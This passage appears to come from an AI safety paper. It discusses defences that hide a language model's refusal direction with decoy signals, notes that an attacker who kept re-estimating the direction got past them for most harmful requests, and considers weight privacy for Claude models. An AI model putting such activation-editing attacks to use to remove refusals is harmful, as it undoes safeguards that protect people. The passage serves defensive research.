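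Defences that hide the refusal direction could be easier to combine with oversight. A developer who adds decoy signals knows what they are and can subtract them before estimating a direction, while an attacker has to find them first. This advantage lasts only while the decoys stay secret. In the tests described earlier, an attacker who kept re-estimating the refusal direction got past the decoys for most harmful requests.

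If a model's weights stay private, its developer can control who edits the activations and has less need to train the model against such edits. The weights of all the Claude models in these evaluations are private, so the trade-off would matter for them mainly if someone stole the weights.
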